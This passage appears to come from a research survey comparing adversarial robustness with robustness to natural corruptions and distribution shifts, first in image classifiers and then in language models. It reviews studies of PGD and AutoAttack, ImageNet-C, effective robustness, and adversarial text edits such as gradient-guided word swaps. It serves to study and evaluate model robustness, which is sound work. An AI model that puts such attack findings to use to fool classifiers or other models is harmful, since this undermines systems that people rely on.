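| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| Shift | 0.89 | 0.81 | −0.08 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

PGD training has a strong effect in the table. It makes the model more robust to some corruptions and less robust to others. The gains add up to 0.38 and the losses to 0.34, so they almost cancel. Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent, but if they were, PGD training would have left each row roughly unchanged.

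### Why Ford and colleagues found a gain

Ford and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and a larger network, Wide ResNet. They used a benchmark of image corruptions at five levels of severity to compare an ordinary model, a publicly available adversarially trained model, and models trained on Gaussian noise. Average accuracy on the corruptions other than Gaussian noise was 76.3 per cent for the ordinary model, 80.9 per cent after adversarial training and 81.2 per cent after training on mild noise. Training on noise also "moderately" improved robustness to 100-step PGD attacks.

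Average accuracy rose, but accuracy again improved on some corruptions and fell on others. Adversarial training raised accuracy on impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) from 53.3 to 68.8 per cent, and on glass blur from 51.1 to 80.2 per cent. It cut accuracy on the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent, and in the densest fog from 76.6 to 44.2 per cent. Noise training cut accuracy even more on these two, to 19.4 per cent on contrast and 38.0 per cent on fog.

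So the two papers largely agree about individual corruptions, and much of their disagreement comes from how much weight each kind gets in the average. Eight of the fifteen corruptions in Ford and colleagues' average are noise or blur, where adversarial training helps most. If the three noises count together as one corruption, and the five blurs as another, the average gain from adversarial training shrinks from 4.6 points to 0.3. Conversely, counting noise three times and blur five times in the table above turns an unchanged mean into a rise from 0.83 to 0.89.

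Weighting can't be the whole explanation, because the difference in scoring would shift the results in the opposite direction. Laugros and colleagues divide by clean accuracy, which raises the scores of adversarially trained models because their clean accuracy is usually lower. Ford and colleagues' gain would look larger on that scale. The choice of corruptions probably explains part of the remaining difference. Ford and colleagues' benchmark includes pixelation and JPEG compression, on which adversarial training gained 11 and 8 points. Laugros and colleagues had discarded JPEG compression as harmless, and included shifts and rotations, on which adversarial training made performance worse.

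The choice of average can reverse the verdict even on a single set of results. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, report both mean accuracy and mean corruption error (mCE), a standard measure that compares a model f with a baseline f₀:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f_0)}.$$

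Here E is the error rate on corruption k at severity s. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved mean accuracy from 77 to 81 per cent but worsened mCE from 100 to 108 (as a percentage of the baseline). The ratio gives great weight to corruptions that the baseline handles well. Errors on brightness rose from 5 to 13 per cent, which counts as 255 on the mCE scale. Errors on glass blur fell from 43 to 20 per cent, which counts as 46, although the number of misclassified images changed much more.

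A model's tolerance of noise can also be narrow. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet model on noise until it correctly classified 57 per cent of pictures with the strongest Gaussian noise. It classified only 10 per cent correctly on the published version of the benchmark, which stores the same noisy pictures as JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference.

### Fine detail and broad changes

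Yin and colleagues attribute the gains and losses to the scale of the patterns that each corruption disturbs. Fourier analysis breaks an image into waves, from low-frequency waves that vary slowly across the whole picture to high-frequency waves that change from pixel to pixel. Noise adds a lot of fine, high-frequency detail, and most kinds of blur remove or change such detail. Fog and loss of contrast mainly alter the broad, low-frequency patterns.

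Ordinary networks rely heavily on fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained one on ImageNet pictures filtered to leave only that detail, and it classified about half of them correctly, although people could barely see anything in them. Noise training and adversarial training both make a network rely on broad patterns instead, so it classifies noisy images more accurately and foggy images less accurately. When Yin and colleagues added noise made up only of the broadest waves, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the networks trained in those two ways.

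The explanation works less well for corruptions of broad patterns. Training on artificial noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog cut accuracy in the densest fog from 74 to 46 per cent, when the explanation implies that it should have helped. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily, but cannot learn to ignore the broad patterns that make up most of a natural image.

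The shift towards broad patterns matters for security because an attacker can target those patterns. PGD produced changes spread across all frequencies against the ordinary network, but the changes that succeeded against the adversarially trained one were concentrated in the broad patterns. On this account, filtering out fine detail would give no protection, and Yin and colleagues cite JPEG compression as a defence that failed. An average over corruptions does not reveal this kind of weakness, but an attacker with the gradients can find it by searching, without knowing about it in advance.

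### Small attacks and large ones

Laugros and colleagues found that corruption training gave no benefit against attacks, while Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit from noise training. The size of the attacks probably explains the difference. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures, adding Gaussian noise to half of them. They then tested networks against an attack limited to only a quarter of one step on the 255-step pixel scale. The ordinary network kept 18.1 per cent accuracy, the noise-trained one 28.1 per cent and an adversarially trained one 58.5 per cent.

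Noise training therefore gave protection, but only against changes far too small to see. The attacks in Laugros and colleagues' tests were about five to fifty times as large. At those sizes, PGD fooled the ordinary network almost every time, and a network that took slightly larger changes to fool would still have failed. Similarly, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack, a stronger and widely used test, pushes nearly all models without adversarial training below 10 per cent accuracy, so it used weaker attacks for its main comparison. Weaker attacks make differences between ordinary models visible, but a model that does well against them may have no protection against a stronger attacker.

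Rusak and colleagues also trained a classifier on noise that falls between random noise and an attack. They trained a second network, a noise generator, to produce the kind of noise most damaging to the classifier, and trained the classifier to resist it. Training could adjust the distribution of the generator's noise, but the generator could not tailor a change to a particular image. To keep the classifier resistant to earlier kinds of noise, they also trained it on noise from old versions of the generator.

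The method worked well against corruptions. On ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 39.2 per cent to 51.1 per cent when the generator treated every pixel separately, and to 50.4 per cent when it could produce small patches of related pixels. Ordinary noise training reached 49.4 per cent. Part of the improvement comes from the benchmark's noise corruptions, but without them the three methods still scored 47 to 48 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for the ordinary network.

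Almost none of the extra tolerance carried over to attacks. The typical amount of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error rose from 39 for the ordinary network to 75 after noise training and 137 after training on learned noise. If errors lay behind flat boundaries, as in the noise-distance formula, the distance to the nearest error should have grown in roughly the same proportion. But after training on learned noise, accuracy under the tiny attack was 28.6 per cent, only half a point higher than after ordinary noise training. Of these results, this is probably the clearest sign that a model can become much more tolerant of noise without becoming much safer from attack.

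The size of the attack also matters when networks are trained on attacks and tested on corruptions. Rusak and colleagues found that a publicly available adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored only 29.1 per cent on ImageNet-C, ten points below the ordinary network. Most of that gap came from a general loss of accuracy, because adversarial training had also reduced the network's accuracy on clean pictures from about 75 to 60.5 per cent. As a share of clean accuracy, accuracy on corrupted pictures fell only slightly, from about 52 to 48 per cent, so the result does not flatly contradict Ford and colleagues.

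Kireev and colleagues showed how to avoid much of that loss by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against attacks of different sizes and testing it on corrupted images. Accuracy on those images was 74.5 per cent after ordinary training, 82.7 per cent after training against changes of up to one step in 255, and 73.8 per cent at the usual limit of eight steps. The one-step training lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 95.1 to 93.3 per cent. Training at the usual limit makes a network resist larger attacks but doesn't improve its accuracy on corrupted images. The best setting therefore depends on whether a developer wants performance on natural variety or protection from attackers.

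It is still odd that training against such tiny changes helps with corruptions, which typically move an image at least ten times as far. In Kireev and colleagues' explanation, noise of a fixed strength puts nearly all noisy copies in a thin shell around the clean image, so a network can learn to handle changes of that size without learning to handle smaller ones, which they call σ-overfitting. An attack used in training searches everywhere within its limit, so the network cannot specialise in the same way. Leaving half of the training images clean fixed much of the problem for noise training and raised its corruption accuracy from 80.5 to 85.0 per cent.

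The benefits were smaller on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best simple form of adversarial training raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5 to 48.4 per cent. The best version of AugMix, which trains on varied mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no attacks, reached 59.3 per cent. Even on CIFAR-10, accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions fell under both adversarial training and noise training. Small differences between papers also deserve some caution, because at the usual attack size Ford and colleagues' network gained 4.6 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, whereas Kireev and colleagues' smaller one lost 0.7.

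### Reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training makes models rely more on spurious features such as the background. Distribution shift often changes the background, while noise and fog degrade the image but leave the object in its usual setting.

Their argument starts from a linear model, which predicts a number Y from a weighted sum of features, ⟨X, θ⟩. An attacker who can change the features by up to ε, and picks the worst change, increases the size of the model's error to

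$$|Y - \langle X, \theta\rangle| + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q.$$

The last term is the attacker's contribution. The measure of the weights' size in it depends on how the attacker is limited. If the limit is on straight-line distance (an ℓ₂ limit), the size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the limit applies to each feature separately (an ℓ∞ limit, like the pixel limit in PGD above), the size is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

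Suppose that a feature of the object predicts the answer with a weight of 1, and that a background feature always equals it in the training data. If the model uses the object feature alone, the attacker can shift its output by up to ε. If it puts half its weight on each feature, its predictions on clean data stay the same, but under an ℓ₂ limit the attacker can shift the output by only √(0.25 + 0.25) × ε, or 0.71ε. Adversarial training therefore favors using the background, because the attacker has to spread a fixed budget over two features. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change both features by the full ε, so splitting the weight doesn't help. Using the background does help under this limit if its feature is numerically larger. For example, if it is always three times the object feature, the model can use it alone with a weight of one third, which reduces the maximum shift to ε/3.

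Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet models, covering two network sizes, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ limits, and five attack sizes for each limit. In one test, they pasted objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class, and measured how much accuracy fell with the random-class backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ₂ models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger drop than ordinarily trained models. For ResNet-50, the relative drop was 9.7 per cent after ordinary training and 18.9 per cent after training against the largest ℓ₂ attack. The linear model also predicts a stronger effect for ℓ₂.

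They found a similar difference between two standard benchmarks. On ImageNet-C, the accuracy of the adversarially trained models fell roughly in line with their clean accuracy. It fell further on ObjectNet, which has photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. Backgrounds may not explain all of that drop, since ObjectNet also changes rotation and viewpoint. Laugros and colleagues' adversarially trained networks also did worse on rotated and shifted images.

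These findings complicate the argument that both kinds of failure have a shared cause in spurious patterns. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a faint red or green tint that usually went with certain classes, then trained networks in the ordinary way. The networks did better under attack when the tint was a more reliable sign of the class, as long as the test images kept the tint. A spurious pattern can therefore protect a model from one kind of attacker while leaving it vulnerable when the scene changes. Removing such patterns would improve general robustness but not necessarily make attacks harder.

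The trade-off has limits, which Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out in an analysis presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. They consider a classifier with one core feature and one spurious feature, and describe how easily each separates the two classes by

$$m = \mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu,$$

where μ gives the position of a class centre (the other class has its centre at −μ) and Σ describes the spread around it. A large m means that the classes hardly overlap. They train a classifier, use it to attack the training data, train a second classifier on the result, and test that one on data in which the spurious feature is no longer informative.

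When the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core feature and nearly always agrees with the label, both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ attacks make the second classifier less robust to the shift, which matches Moayeri and colleagues' result. But if the spurious feature is only moderately reliable, or the core feature is easier to separate, ℓ∞ attacks can improve robustness. Simulations confirmed this pattern, including some with standard adversarial training, which generates new attacks on the data at every step.

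The calculations use very small attacks, like those in Kireev and colleagues' best results, and nobody has a good way to measure m for the features in real photographs. Wang and colleagues tested only linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. Their analysis shows that adversarial training doesn't have to cause harm, but a developer can't use the analysis to predict whether the training will harm a particular model.

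### Which direction transfers more

Laugros and colleagues also trained networks directly for each goal, which allows a rough comparison of the two directions. Training on the corruptions themselves raised the noise score from 0.81 to 0.96 and the blur score from 0.78 to 0.95. PGD training used neither corruption but reached 0.95 and 0.94, more than nine-tenths of the gain from direct training. In the other direction, training on all ten corruptions improved the white-box PGD score by 0.01, about a fortieth of the 0.42 gain from PGD training. Even against the tiny attacks in Rusak and colleagues' experiment, noise training gave only a quarter of the benefit of adversarial training under the pixel limit, and slightly under half under the limit on straight-line distance.

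Training against attacks thus improves robustness to corruptions much more than training on corruptions improves robustness to attacks. It helps most with noise, many blurs and pixelation, provided that the training attack is small enough to preserve clean accuracy. It usually reduces accuracy under severe fog and low contrast, and can also reduce it on objects that have moved or appear against an unfamiliar background. For security, the relevant question is whether training on corruptions protects against attacks. In the experiments, noise training gave some protection against minute changes, but corruption training gave practically none against attacks of ordinary size.

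Adversarial training is still widely used, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as able to withstand strong adaptive attacks. But resistance to one family of attacks does not always extend to another. According to *Generalist++* (2025), robustness drops sharply when the attacker has a different distance limit from the one used in training. For example, a network trained to resist faint changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few.

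## Comparisons across many image models

Controlled training experiments compare networks that differ in one respect. Someone choosing between finished models instead needs to know whether the model that scores best on noisy or unfamiliar pictures will also be the hardest to attack. The prediction claim is that it will, and researchers have tested this on hundreds of existing models.

Scores for the two kinds of robustness can correlate across models even if improving one does nothing for the other. Suppose every model keeps 80 per cent of its clean accuracy on noisy pictures and 10 per cent under attack. Models with clean accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 per cent will then score 48, 56 and 64 per cent on noise, and 6, 7 and 8 per cent under attack. The scores correlate perfectly, but only because the models differ in clean accuracy, since each loses the same share of it to noise and the same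 share to attack. Differences in training can also produce a correlation, if the developers who collect the most varied pictures also do the most adversarial training.

### Subtracting what accuracy predicts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The models included 78 with standard training, 86 with some technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than usual. Some conditions were synthetic shifts, which alter existing pictures. These included 38 corruptions and several PGD attacks. Others were natural shifts, which use unaltered photographs from a different source. The main natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

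Among the standard models, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues therefore subtracted the predicted part and called the remainder effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the accuracy a standard model with the same acc₁ would reach on the shifted test. β comes from a straight line fitted through the standard models' accuracies after converting them to log-odds, ln(x/(1−x)).

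Suppose the line predicts that a shift multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.607. Model A scores 80 per cent on the standard test and 75 per cent on the shifted one, and model B scores 90 and 76 per cent. Model A's odds on the standard test are 4 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 2.43 to 1 after the shift, or 70.8 per cent. Its effective robustness is 75 − 70.8 = 4.2 points. Model B's odds of 9 to 1 become 5.46 to 1, or 84.5 per cent, so its effective robustness is 76 − 84.5 = −8.5 points. Model B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted pictures, but only because it was much more accurate on the standard test.

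A technique can also raise effective robustness by lowering clean accuracy, because the line then predicts lower accuracy on shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the model's accuracy on shifted data with the technique minus its accuracy without it.

More recent benchmarks still have to separate robustness from accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025) varies the strength of shifts such as snow or a painting style. It found that larger models were more robust, but attributed part of this to their higher accuracy on ordinary pictures.

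### Attacked pictures and new photographs

After adjusting for accuracy, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts poorly predicted robustness on new photographs. Across the models without standard training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to PGD attacks. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear fit would explain about 6 per cent of the variation for corruptions and less than 1 per cent for attacks. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most two steps in 255, which was small enough that ordinary models could still differ in their robustness to them.

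The results differed on a test made from video. For each video, Taori and colleagues scored a model on whichever of about twenty neighbouring frames it handled worst. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, and choosing the worst one is a very limited version of an attacker's search. But the ResNet-50 models with robustness training were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on these frames, on average, than the ordinary version, because they had lost more clean accuracy than they gained in stability.

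ImageNet-A, another of the natural tests, contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. So inputs selected to defeat one model soon became easy for slightly better ones. A fixed set of attacks can go out of date in the same way, but an attacker would select new inputs against the new model.

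Corruption tests may be more useful for predicting which pictures a model will get wrong than for ranking models. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, studied how 44 classifiers handled photographs of pictures shown on a screen or printed on paper. They took the pictures that a model had classified correctly and ranked them by the probability it gave the right label under synthetic corruptions. Under mild conditions, the riskiest 20 per cent of pictures contained 67 per cent of the failures on screens and 45 per cent of those on prints. When the pictures were ranked by the model's confidence on the clean version instead, the riskiest 20 per cent contained 58 and 36 per cent. Nobody had optimised the pictures to cause these failures.

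### How training data distorts the comparison

In Taori and colleagues' tests, only training on larger and more diverse datasets improved effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains were small and inconsistent. In the best case, extra data reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23. More data alone doesn't seem to improve effective robustness. Training on random subsets of ImageNet, down to one image in 32, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

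CLIP learns from pictures and their captions, and classifies a new picture by matching it with the names of the possible classes. Early CLIP models had exceptionally high effective robustness, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) used the subset result to rule out the size of the training set as the cause. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) later varied which pictures CLIP trained on. This changed CLIP's effective robustness on artworks and sketches, but hardly changed it on ordinary photographs.

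Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that subtracting predicted accuracy from actual accuracy on shifted images gives misleading results when models learn from different data. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a large collection of captioned photographs. The CLIP models looked more robust when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was accuracy on YFCC pictures. A model tends to score lower on a baseline test that doesn't match its training data, so its predicted accuracy on shifted images is too low and the difference looks like robustness.

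To address this, Shi and colleagues predicted accuracy on shifted data from both baselines at once. For CLIP models trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web images, average effective robustness then fell from 5.96 points to zero. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the fit explained 98 per cent of the variation, up from 22 per cent. The method needs a test set that matches each model's training data, which is impossible to build for a commercial model whose developer keeps that data private.

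### Adversarial robustness on shifted pictures

Adversarial robustness is measured on a particular set of pictures and might not hold on others. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 models, nearly all trained to resist attacks, on both familiar and shifted pictures. They used a white-box attack that gave almost the same results as AutoAttack but ran about 32 times faster.

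For most shifts, adversarial accuracy on familiar pictures predicted adversarial accuracy on shifted ones, with a straight line explaining more than 90 per cent of the variation. But the lines are often shallow. In fog, an ImageNet model gains only about one point of adversarial accuracy for every ten it gains on familiar pictures. If the lines continued to a model with perfect adversarial accuracy on familiar pictures, that model would average only 43 per cent on shifted ImageNet pictures. No existing model is close to perfect, so this figure is more useful for describing current methods than for forecasting.

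Li and colleagues also report that the most robust models lose the most. Averaged over shifted pictures and unfamiliar kinds of attack, the top CIFAR-10 model's score fell from 70.7 to 40.1 per cent, and a much weaker model's fell from 43.3 to 25.0 per cent. The top model lost more points, but both kept about 57 per cent of their original scores.

The line fitted much worse for noise, fog, low contrast, artistic renditions and ImageNet-A. The most extreme exception was a training method called HAT, whose adversarial accuracy fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average fall of 9. Scores on familiar pictures did not predict this drop. A HAT model ranked 22nd on those pictures, but 57th once Li and colleagues counted the shifts and unfamiliar attacks.

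Real attackers can choose among many attacks, and some changes of attack weakened the prediction further. Adversarial accuracy under one distance limit predicted accuracy under a larger limit or another simple measure of distance well, with a linear fit explaining at least 70 per cent of the variation. But for CIFAR-10 models trained under a limit on pixel changes, it explained almost none of the variation under an attack that bends the picture slightly, or under one that limits the change in the picture as measured by a model of human perception.

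The strong correlations are between one measure of adversarial robustness and another, so they are not evidence that general robustness predicts resistance to attack. Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between ordinary accuracy and adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, and only a weak one on ImageNet. They also tested two leading models from a public ranking for corruption robustness, one of them by Kireev and colleagues. These models classified 83.5 and 80.3 per cent of shifted pictures correctly, but only 1.0 and 0.1 per cent of unshifted pictures when under attack. A small network with standard adversarial training scored 64.6 per cent on shifted pictures and 49.4 per cent under attack.

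### Attacks without an attacker

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, reached a conclusion that seems much more encouraging. They tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures, and found that the attack success rate falls with the logarithm of model size:

$$\text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39 \log_{10} N,$$

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The success rate is the share of pictures a model originally got right that it gets wrong after the change, averaged over six categories of test. The formula gives 34 per cent for a model with 100 million parameters and 21 per cent for one with a billion.

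None of the six categories optimises its images against the target model. One changes the hue, saturation, contrast or brightness by a random amount. Two lay fixed patterns of circles or polygons over the picture, and a fourth pastes the object onto a black or patterned background. The remaining two are ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Zimmerli and colleagues call these black-box attacks because they need no access to the model's weights. But a black-box attacker can observe the model's answers and adjust the next attempt, which never happens in these tests.

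The formula therefore describes general input robustness. It is decent evidence that larger image models handle varied pictures better, but it can't show that they resist an adaptive attacker, let alone that larger language models resist jailbreaks. Zimmerli and colleagues propose gradient-based attacks as the next step.

Considered alone, ten times more training data went with a success rate 3.16 points lower. But the larger models in the study usually had more data as well, so this figure also reflected differences in size. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of ten times more parameters was 12.53 points. Even this fit doesn't separate size from the newer designs and training methods that often come with it.

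Ranking models by their average result over fixed tests can also give a different order from ranking them by the test that works best for an attacker. Masks had average success rates of 24.0 and 27.1 per cent against two CLIP models with the same design but different training data, so the first model looks safer. With the most opaque circular mask, the rates were 87.7 and 83.0 per cent. An attacker who could only pick one mask from the study's list would therefore beat both models most of the time, and would succeed more often against the first.

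### Both kinds of test on the same models

*Beyond Accuracy* tests 326 image models for both adversarial and natural robustness, using attacks that follow each model's own gradients. It measures natural robustness on five image collections in unusual styles, including sketches, silhouettes and ImageNet-R, and expresses every score as a share of clean accuracy. Across the models, robustness to attack did not correlate statistically significantly with robustness to corruptions or to unusual styles.

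An earlier study had found positive correlations. These reappeared when *Beyond Accuracy* repeated the calculation on a smaller group of models like the ones in that study, at 0.65 for corruptions and 0.69 for unusual styles. Both correlations were negative among convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, but positive among transformers, the design that language models also use. A correlation across existing models therefore depends partly on which models the researchers included.

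Comparisons between matched groups of models are more informative. *Beyond Accuracy* bases its main scores on FGSM and a ten-step PGD attack, but also reports results under the stronger AutoAttack.

| Change from ordinary training | Unusual styles | Corruptions | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
| Larger dataset (transformers) | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
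| Pre-training without labels, then fine-tuning | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| A1, a long training recipe | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Vision-language training | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.01 |

Pre-training without labels appears to improve all kinds of robustness, but there is no gain under AutoAttack. The discrepancy is more serious for the A1 models, which look nearly as robust as adversarially trained models under FGSM and PGD but keep only 5 per cent of their clean accuracy under AutoAttack. The two weaker attacks evidently missed many of these models' errors. A larger limit on the size of AutoAttack's changes is unlikely to explain the drop, because the adversarially trained models did better under AutoAttack than under the weaker attacks.

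The A1 models may also have helped hide a correlation in the full set, since they score high under weak attacks but very poorly on corruptions. Replacing the weak attacks with AutoAttack did not change any of the statistically significant correlations, but nearly all the models then scored close to zero, so there was little variation left to correlate with anything.

Vision-language models, which include CLIP, learn from pictures and text together. In *Beyond Accuracy*, they were on average as accurate on unusual styles as on ordinary photographs, a ratio of 1.00, compared with 0.56 for the matched models. Their lower clean accuracy, 74 per cent against 81, raises this ratio, but far too little to explain the difference. Larger training sets don't fully explain it either, because vision-language models also beat other models trained on similar amounts of data. Yet under AutoAttack they kept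 about 1 per cent of their clean accuracy, less than the ordinary models they had outperformed on sketches and silhouettes.

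## Text studies using fixed benchmarks

Most text studies test every model on the same fixed list of texts, which are either unfamiliar or have fooled another model. Several studies have used such lists to check whether models that handle unfamiliar text also resist hostile text.

### How the benchmarks are built

| Test | Harmless example | What a robust model does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: new domain | A model trained on film reviews reads "The noodles came cold and late." | Calls it negative |
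| Ordinary: paraphrase | "When does the library open?" becomes "What time do the library's doors open?" | Gives the same answer |
| Ordinary: behavioural checklist | "Is Ana taller than Ben?" and "Is Ben shorter than Ana?" | Recognises one question asked twice |
| Ordinary: contrast set | "The ending saved the film" becomes "The ending ruined the film" | Switches from positive to negative |
| Adversarial: character change | "A wonderful film" becomes "A wonderfu1 film" | Still calls it positive |
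| Adversarial: word swap | "A gripping story" becomes "An absorbing story" | Still calls it positive |
| Adversarial: human-written trap | "The museum opened in 1990 and moved to its present site ten years later." Was it there in 1995? | Answers no |

Researchers can test a model on new domains with little new writing by training it on one existing collection and testing it on another. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) paired short reviews by film critics with long ones by the public, and split restaurant reviews by type of food. Some shifts had little effect even on early models. When they trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another in telephone transcripts, it scored 81.4 per cent on other telephone transcripts, 82.3 per cent on letters and 80.8 per cent on face-to-face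 conversations.

Checklists test basic skills one at a time, such as handling negation or the order of events. Some items are simple questions, while others change an input in a way that should either preserve or alter the answer. In a contrast set, a model gets credit only if it answers every version of an example correctly, which is hard for a model that relies on a superficial cue.

For the adversarial sets, a program edits characters or words until a classifier changes its answer, or people write questions that exploit a model's weaknesses. The edits can look just like ordinary typos, but how they are chosen matters. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the same share of words either at random or by following the model's gradients. The gradient-guided replacements disrupted behaviour more in all six models tested.

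Much of this advantage may disappear when researchers save such texts and give them to a different model, as it did with the photographs in ImageNet-A. The texts are then partly just odd text, so a good score on a fixed adversarial set can reflect general robustness to varied inputs. Scores on the two kinds of benchmark are therefore likely to correlate somewhat, even if neither predicts much about how a model will fare against an attacker who adapts.

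### Two repairs tested on both kinds of text

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*. They took one method designed to handle unfamiliar text and one designed to resist attacks, and tested each on both kinds of benchmark. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, all open models from 2023.

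The study used two adversarial datasets, PromptRobust and AdvGLUE++. From PromptRobust, it used film-review sentences under five types of attack. AdvGLUE++ covers sentiment and three tasks on how sentences or questions relate to each other. For unfamiliar data, the study used 300 product reviews from the online shop Flipkart and 100 medical cases from the DDXPlus dataset.

In the method for unfamiliar data, in-context rewriting, a language model is given some ordinary examples and rewrites the input in their style before the main model classifies it. In the method for defending against attacks, the analytic hierarchy process, a model looks for suspicious parts of the input, corrects them, compares the two versions and repeats this until the text seems clean. It then answers and checks its answer.

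Rewriting raised accuracy on PromptRobust from 0.774 to 0.809 for Llama 2 13B, but lowered it from 0.802 to 0.692 for Mixtral. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, that Yang and colleagues found with rewriting and with the original version of the hierarchy method.

| Model and method | PromptRobust | AdvGLUE++ | Flipkart | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, rewriting | −0.4 | +7.6 | −4.0 | +46.0 (probably +2.0) |
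| Llama 2 13B, rewriting | +3.5 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −5.0 |
| Mixtral, rewriting | −11.0 | +5.8 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, hierarchy | −9.2 | +1.2 | +6.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, hierarchy | −19.1 | −7.2 | +4.8 | −1.5 |
| Mixtral, hierarchy | +5.3 | −1.2 | +4.0 | +6.6 |

The 46-point gain is almost certainly a misprint. It depends on an accuracy of 0.600 printed beside a recall of 0.160, and accuracy and recall are identical everywhere else in the DDXPlus results.

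Yang and colleagues also adapted the hierarchy method's instructions to unfamiliar data. On Flipkart, this version raised accuracy by 10.0 points for Llama 2 7B, 10.6 for Llama 2 13B and 3.7 for Mixtral. On DDXPlus, it raised Mixtral's accuracy by 23.0 points and Llama 2 13B's by 0.8, but lowered Llama 2 7B's by 8.9. They report no results for this version on the adversarial datasets, so the study doesn't show whether adapting to unfamiliar data also helps against adversarial inputs.

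Neither method reliably produced the kind of robustness it was meant for. Rewriting lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar Flipkart reviews for both Llama models. The hierarchy method lowered accuracy in four of the six adversarial tests, yet raised it on Flipkart for every model. Because the methods failed so often at their intended purposes, the experiment provides little evidence about whether one kind of robustness transfers to the other.

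Yang and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each model. On each dataset, they rescaled the accuracies so that the worst method scored 0 and the best scored 1. They then plotted adversarial scores against scores on unfamiliar data and used the slope of the best-fitting line as the correlation. It was neutral for Llama 2 7B, negative for Llama 2 13B and positive for Mixtral.

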